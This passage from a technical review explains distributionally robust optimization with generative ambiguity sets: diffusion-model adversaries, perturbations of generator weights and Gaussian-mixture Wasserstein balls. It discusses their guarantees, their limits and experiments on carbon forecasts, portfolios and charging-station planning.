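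The Kullback–Leibler limit removes much of a generator's freedom, because the adversary can again only reweight the training distribution. The follow-up *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (2022) therefore replaces the generator with a network that outputs the weight of each example. This network doesn't have to model language, but it can't produce new text.

### A diffusion model as the ambiguity set

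*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (Wen and Yang, 2026) removes the restriction to existing data. Its method, GAS-DRO, usually uses a diffusion model. Training adds Gaussian noise to real data over many steps and teaches a network with weights φ to predict that noise. The model then generates new data by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

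Let P_φ be the distribution of the generated data, and let J(φ) be the weighted average squared error in predicting the noise added to the reference data. Wen and Yang call J the reconstruction loss. The robust problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\varphi}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim P_\varphi}\,\ell(\theta,v)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\varphi)\le\varepsilon .$$

The adversary can change the generator's weights to produce more harmful data as long as the generator still denoises the reference data well. An earlier formulation, *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025), uses the same kind of constraint. *3D-Learning* (2026) applies this constraint to models whose predictions are used to make a decision.

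To show that the constraint keeps P_φ close to the reference, Wen and Yang prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(P,P_\varphi)\ \le\ J(\varphi)+R+C,$$

where R and C don't depend on φ. R measures how far the fully noised data are from pure noise, and good designs make it almost zero. C depends on the entropy of P. The order of the two distributions matters, because this divergence can stay finite when the generator produces outcomes that P does not.

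The bound is weaker than it looks because KL(P, P_φ) is, apart from a constant, minus the average log-likelihood of the reference data, so it leaves the same gap as before. With a divergence of 0.1, the generator can still put 9.5% of its probability anywhere. The generator's architecture and original training keep the generated data realistic, and the theorem covers neither. The bound is also uninformative if P is the empirical distribution, because the divergence between a set of atoms and a density is infinite. P therefore has to be a population distribution with a density, whereas the program computes J from a sample, and a generator that has memorised the sample can score well.

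### Training against the generator

The expected loss depends on φ through hundreds of random denoising steps. Wen and Yang avoid differentiating through them by using an identity from reinforcement learning:

$$\nabla_\varphi\,\mathbb{E}_{v\sim P_\varphi}\,\ell(\theta,v)=\mathbb{E}_{P_\varphi}\big[\ell(\theta,v)\,\nabla_\varphi\log p_\varphi(\text{path})\big],$$

where the path is the sequence of partly denoised versions that ends at v. The update makes paths that end in high losses more likely. It uses only the value of the loss, so unlike a gradient-based proximal step it could handle a loss that jumps, such as a flood. Training alternates between the two sides:

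1. Generate data, compute the losses, and update φ to raise the expected loss minus λJ(φ).
2. Raise the multiplier λ if J exceeds ε, and lower it otherwise.
3. After several such rounds, generate a dataset and use it to update θ.

For stability, Wen and Yang update φ with proximal policy optimisation, which ignores gains from moving a path's probability beyond set limits. In the experiments, these limits were 0.6 and 1.4 times the path's probability under a reference model. To save time, they fine-tuned only the last 15 of the 500 denoising steps.

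They prove that after K rounds the adversary's average loss is within order 1/√K of the highest loss in the set, and that J exceeds its limit on average by at most the same order. For a smooth, bounded loss, θ then approaches a stationary point, up to errors from the adversary and from the finite numbers of generated points and updates. But the proof assumes that step 1 finds the exact maximum each time. For a diffusion network this maximisation is non-concave, so a few gradient steps may not solve it. The theorem therefore explains how λ settles, but a poorly trained generator still underestimates the worst-case loss, as a poorly trained transport map does.

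A further result bounds the extra error caused by the generator's limits. If some generator within the budget comes within W1 distance Γ of the true worst case, this error is at most Γ times the steepest slope of the loss in v. For the newsvendor, whose steepest slope is 3, a Γ of 2 papers adds at most 6 to the error. The result gives no bound for the flood wall, because its loss jumps.

### Forecasts for other regions

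Wen and Yang tested the method on forecasts of carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity. They trained on 438 sequences of hourly data from California for 2023 and 2024, then tested on 14 datasets from other years and from Texas, Queensland and the United Kingdom. The table gives the mean squared error averaged over the 14 datasets, the error on the worst one, and the training time.

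| Method | Average error | Worst error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0450 | 0.0946 | 143 s |
| Ordinary training with generated data | 0.0271 | 0.0834 | 130 s |
| Kullback–Leibler DRO | 0.0288 | 0.0831 | 149 s |
| Wasserstein DRO, approximate | 0.0342 | 0.0879 | 2,896 s |
| P-DRO | 0.0259 | 0.0820 | 1,799 s |
| DRAGEN | 0.0230 | 0.0681 | 2,191 s |
| GAS-DRO, diffusion model | 0.0163 | 0.0509 | 1,897 s |
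| GAS-DRO, variational autoencoder | 0.0168 | 0.0463 | 494 s |

A variational autoencoder is a generator that turns a short random code into data. DRAGEN, by Ren and Majumdar, also uses one, but puts a Wasserstein ball around the codes.

GAS-DRO had the lowest error on every dataset, but much of the gain came from the generated data. Adding diffusion-generated sequences to ordinary training lowered the average error by 0.0179, which is 62% of the total reduction, and took hardly any extra training time. The adversary accounts for the other 38%.

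We can learn little about Wasserstein balls in general from the comparison with Wasserstein DRO, because that baseline solves an approximate adversarial problem. The experiment includes neither Sinkhorn DRO nor a learned transport map, and the results have no standard errors. Wen and Yang chose ε = 0.015 because it gave the best average performance on their validation datasets; smaller and larger values did worse. If those datasets contained similar regional shifts, a user with data from only one region could not choose ε this way.

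A larger generator helped modestly. Halving the width of the diffusion network raised the average error from 0.0163 to 0.0178 and the worst-case error from 0.0509 to 0.0608. But the variational autoencoder had the lowest worst-case error, and it trained in about a quarter of the time the full diffusion model took.

The type of disturbance mattered as well. When Wen and Yang added smooth, correlated noise to the test data, the average error was 0.0727 for ordinary training, 0.0657 for Wasserstein DRO and 0.0171 for GAS-DRO. A dataset's distance from the training data did not reliably predict GAS-DRO's error. Queensland's 2021 data were the furthest away, at a Wasserstein distance of 0.31, but GAS-DRO's error there was 0.0186. Its highest error, 0.0509, was on Queensland's 2023 data, at a distance of 0.20.

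### Perturbing a trained simulator

Some generators produce samples but no likelihood, so a limit based on likelihood isn't available. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Sampler-Robust Optimization under Generative Models*, limit the change in the generator's weights instead. Let G_φ turn random noise z into an outcome v = G_φ(z), and let φ̂ be the weights after ordinary training. With N draws of noise, the problem is

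$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\varphi-\hat\varphi\|\le\delta}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ell\big(\theta,G_\varphi(z_i)\big).$$

For a small δ, the adversary takes a single step of length δ from φ̂ in the direction that raises the average loss fastest. For a larger δ, the program alternates between updating φ and θ, taking much smaller steps for φ.

Two errors affect a decision based on simulations: the generator may be wrong, and N samples give only an estimate of its expected loss. Zhang and Li cover both in one guarantee. They assume that some φ within δ of φ̂ reproduces the true distribution exactly. With high probability, every decision θ then satisfies

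$$\text{true loss}\ \le\ \text{simulated worst-case loss}+e_N-s .$$

Here e_N is the simulation error, which shrinks like 1/√N, and s is the smallest amount, over all decisions, by which the exact worst-case loss exceeds the true loss. If e_N is 0.02 and s is 0.015, the user has to add only the difference, 0.005, to the simulated worst-case loss.

The number of weights in the generator doesn't appear in e_N, which is unusual for a result about large networks. It is absent because the bound only limits how far the exact worst case can exceed the simulated one. For each θ, the weights that maximise the exact expected loss don't depend on the random draws, so an ordinary bound for a single generator applies to them. The simulated worst case is at least as large as the simulated loss at those weights, so only the variety of possible decisions adds to the error.

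A user can't calculate s, because it depends on the true distribution. s is also zero whenever some decision, such as holding only cash, has the same loss under every outcome. The assumption about φ is hard to judge, because the same distance between weights can correspond to different changes in the data distribution. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves every sample unchanged, but a ball of radius δ around the new weights contains a different set of distributions from a ball of the same radius around the old ones.

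Zhang and Li tested the method on stock portfolios using a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to fool a second network. In a controlled experiment, one generator stood in for the real market and another learned from its output. The ordinary portfolio had an average simulated utility of 0.0103 but a true expected utility of only 0.0045. The robust portfolio had an average simulated utility of 0.0028 and the same true expected utility, 0.0045. The robust method therefore made the forecast cautious rather than overoptimistic, but did not improve expected utility. It did reduce risk, lowering the average maximum drawdown (the largest fall from a peak) from 6.3% to 3.9%.

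On real returns, with ten stocks picked at random in each run, the standard deviation of daily returns fell from 1.86% to 1.34% and the maximum drawdown from 14.8% to 10.2%. The mean daily return rose from 0.051% to 0.057%, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. The only baseline was the same portfolio problem without an adversary, so a Wasserstein ball or a more risk-averse utility might have reduced risk just as much.

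Zhang and Li also excluded one of the 20 real-data runs because its generator failed a check for problems such as collapse, where a GAN produces only a few kinds of output. This is sensible when comparing portfolios, but the assumption about φ is least plausible for a collapsed generator, so the results apply to generators that have passed such a check.

### Balls of Gaussian mixtures

A fitted density with a known formula makes the set easier to describe. Dey and Mehrotra (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set*, use Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted averages of normal distributions. The exact W2 formula for normal distributions, used earlier in one dimension, extends to means m₁ and m₂ and covariance matrices Q₁ and Q₂:

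$$W_2^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{tr}\Big(Q_1+Q_2-2\big(Q_1^{1/2}Q_2Q_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

The trace term is the squared Bures–Wasserstein distance between the covariances.

The squared W2 distance between two normal distributions is the sum of the squared differences in their means and standard deviations. If the adversary must choose a normal distribution, a W2 radius of 0.5 therefore limits it to a disc of radius 0.5 around the river's fitted mean and standard deviation. The highest probability of the river reaching 3 metres is then 7.5%. If the adversary could choose any distribution within the same radius, it could raise this probability to 21% by moving lower heights to exactly 3 metres, as before, but a real river is unlikely to stop level with the top of the wall so often. Restricting the adversary to normal distributions also makes protection cheaper, because a worst-case failure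 probability of 5% requires a wall of 3.35 metres, compared with 4.24 metres for the ball around the raw readings.

A single normal distribution is a poor reference when the data form clusters. Dey and Mehrotra generated points from three separate clusters and fitted a single normal distribution and a mixture to them. A ball around the single normal distribution would need a W2 radius of 2.23 to include the mixture, so it would also include many irrelevant distributions.

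To compare two mixtures, Dey and Mehrotra build on a distance by Delon and Desolneux that moves mass between whole components. If q_kl is the mass moved from component k to component l, the transport cost is the sum of q_kl times the squared distance between the two components. Dey and Mehrotra extend this distance to components whose means and covariances vary continuously, and prove that under suitable conditions it is equivalent to the ordinary W2 distance.

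If the components are fixed in advance, every distribution in the set has a density, but the adversary can only reweight the components, much as a Kullback–Leibler adversary reweights data points. Dey and Mehrotra compared this set with one in which the components can move. They used both sets to plan the energy allocation of an electric-vehicle charging station so that it would meet a requirement with a target probability. The table shows the range, across settings, of how often the plans met the requirement on new data.

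| Target | Fixed components | Means can move by 5% | Means can move by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.76–94.88% | 95.04–96.41% | 95.87–97.71% |
| 97% | 94.09–95.30% | 96.21–97.36% | 96.79–98.45% |
| 99% | 95.57–96.04% | 97.45–98.49% | 98.10–99.17% |

The plans based on fixed components never reached the target. Increasing the radius from at most 0.01 to 5 or 10 didn't help, and the results at 5 and 10 were identical, as one would expect if reweighting had already reached its limit. A density alone was therefore not enough, and the improvement came from letting the components move.

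The plans with movable components cost 1.5% to 5% more, and finding them took between 4.6 hours and the 24-hour limit. The algorithm adds components to a list until no new component makes the worst case noticeably worse. In theory it reaches any chosen accuracy, but the experiments used a local search to find new components, which could have missed the worst ones. The user also has to decide how far the means may move, and this choice had more effect than the limits on the covariances.

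### Reach, realism and coverage

The sets differ in which new outcomes they allow, in what keeps those outcomes realistic, and in when they contain the true shifted distribution.

| Ambiguity set | Outcomes absent from the data | What keeps them realistic | When it contains the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted sample | None | All are real records | New data repeat recorded values |
| Wasserstein ball around the sample | Any, if the move is within budget | Only the distance moved | The shift is within the radius |
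| Generator with limited reconstruction loss | Those the generator can produce | The generator's design and training | The generator can produce the shift and still fits the old data |
| Ball around a generator's weights | Those that nearby generators can produce | The generator's design and training | Nearby weights reproduce the shift |
| Mixture with fixed components | Any value, but from known clusters | The fitted clusters | Only the clusters' shares change |
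| Mixture with movable components | Also from shifted or stretched clusters | Limits on means and covariances | Known clusters move within the limits |

Because generators in GAS-DRO's ambiguity set must fit the old data, the set suits deployments that add new cases to old ones better than deployments that replace the old cases. Suppose a hospital moves from one type of scanner to another and never sees an old-style image again. A generator that produced only the new images would denoise the old ones badly, so it would fall outside the set even if old and new images differed only by a small change in brightness. A mixture of old and new images would fit much better. A Wasserstein ball can also include a complete replacement if the new distribution is a short distance from the old one. Wen and Yang's test regions do replace the training region completely. Their results suggest that GAS-DRO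 can help with such shifts, but don't show that the test distributions were in the set.

Rare events are the greater risk. If an event has a 0.1% chance of appearing in each of 438 independent sequences, the probability that it appears in none of them is 65%. A generator trained on a sample without the event has no example of it to learn from. Even if the generator can produce the event by combining familiar features, the adversary may not find it, because the adversary's updates only reinforce outcomes that have already been generated. An outcome with a probability of one in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 generated samples.

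Gaussian mixtures have a similar weakness. With enough components they can approximate any distribution, but a fit to limited data won't place a component where there are no observations. Suppose dam releases shift 6% of the probability from a river level of 2 metres to 4 metres. The squared distance from the three readings is 0.06 × 2² = 0.24, which is within the W2 budget of 0.25, so the 4.24-metre wall allows for the releases. No normal distribution within 0.5 of the fitted one gives more than a 2.1% chance of reaching 4 metres. A town that relied on these distributions would build a 3.35-metre wall and be flooded by every such release.

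If the town knows about the dam, it can add a component for dam releases to its mixture before the adversary starts. Wen and Yang similarly propose building knowledge of the deployment environment into the generator. The Wasserstein ball can account for releases even if nobody has thought of the dam, but the town then has to build a wall almost a metre higher.
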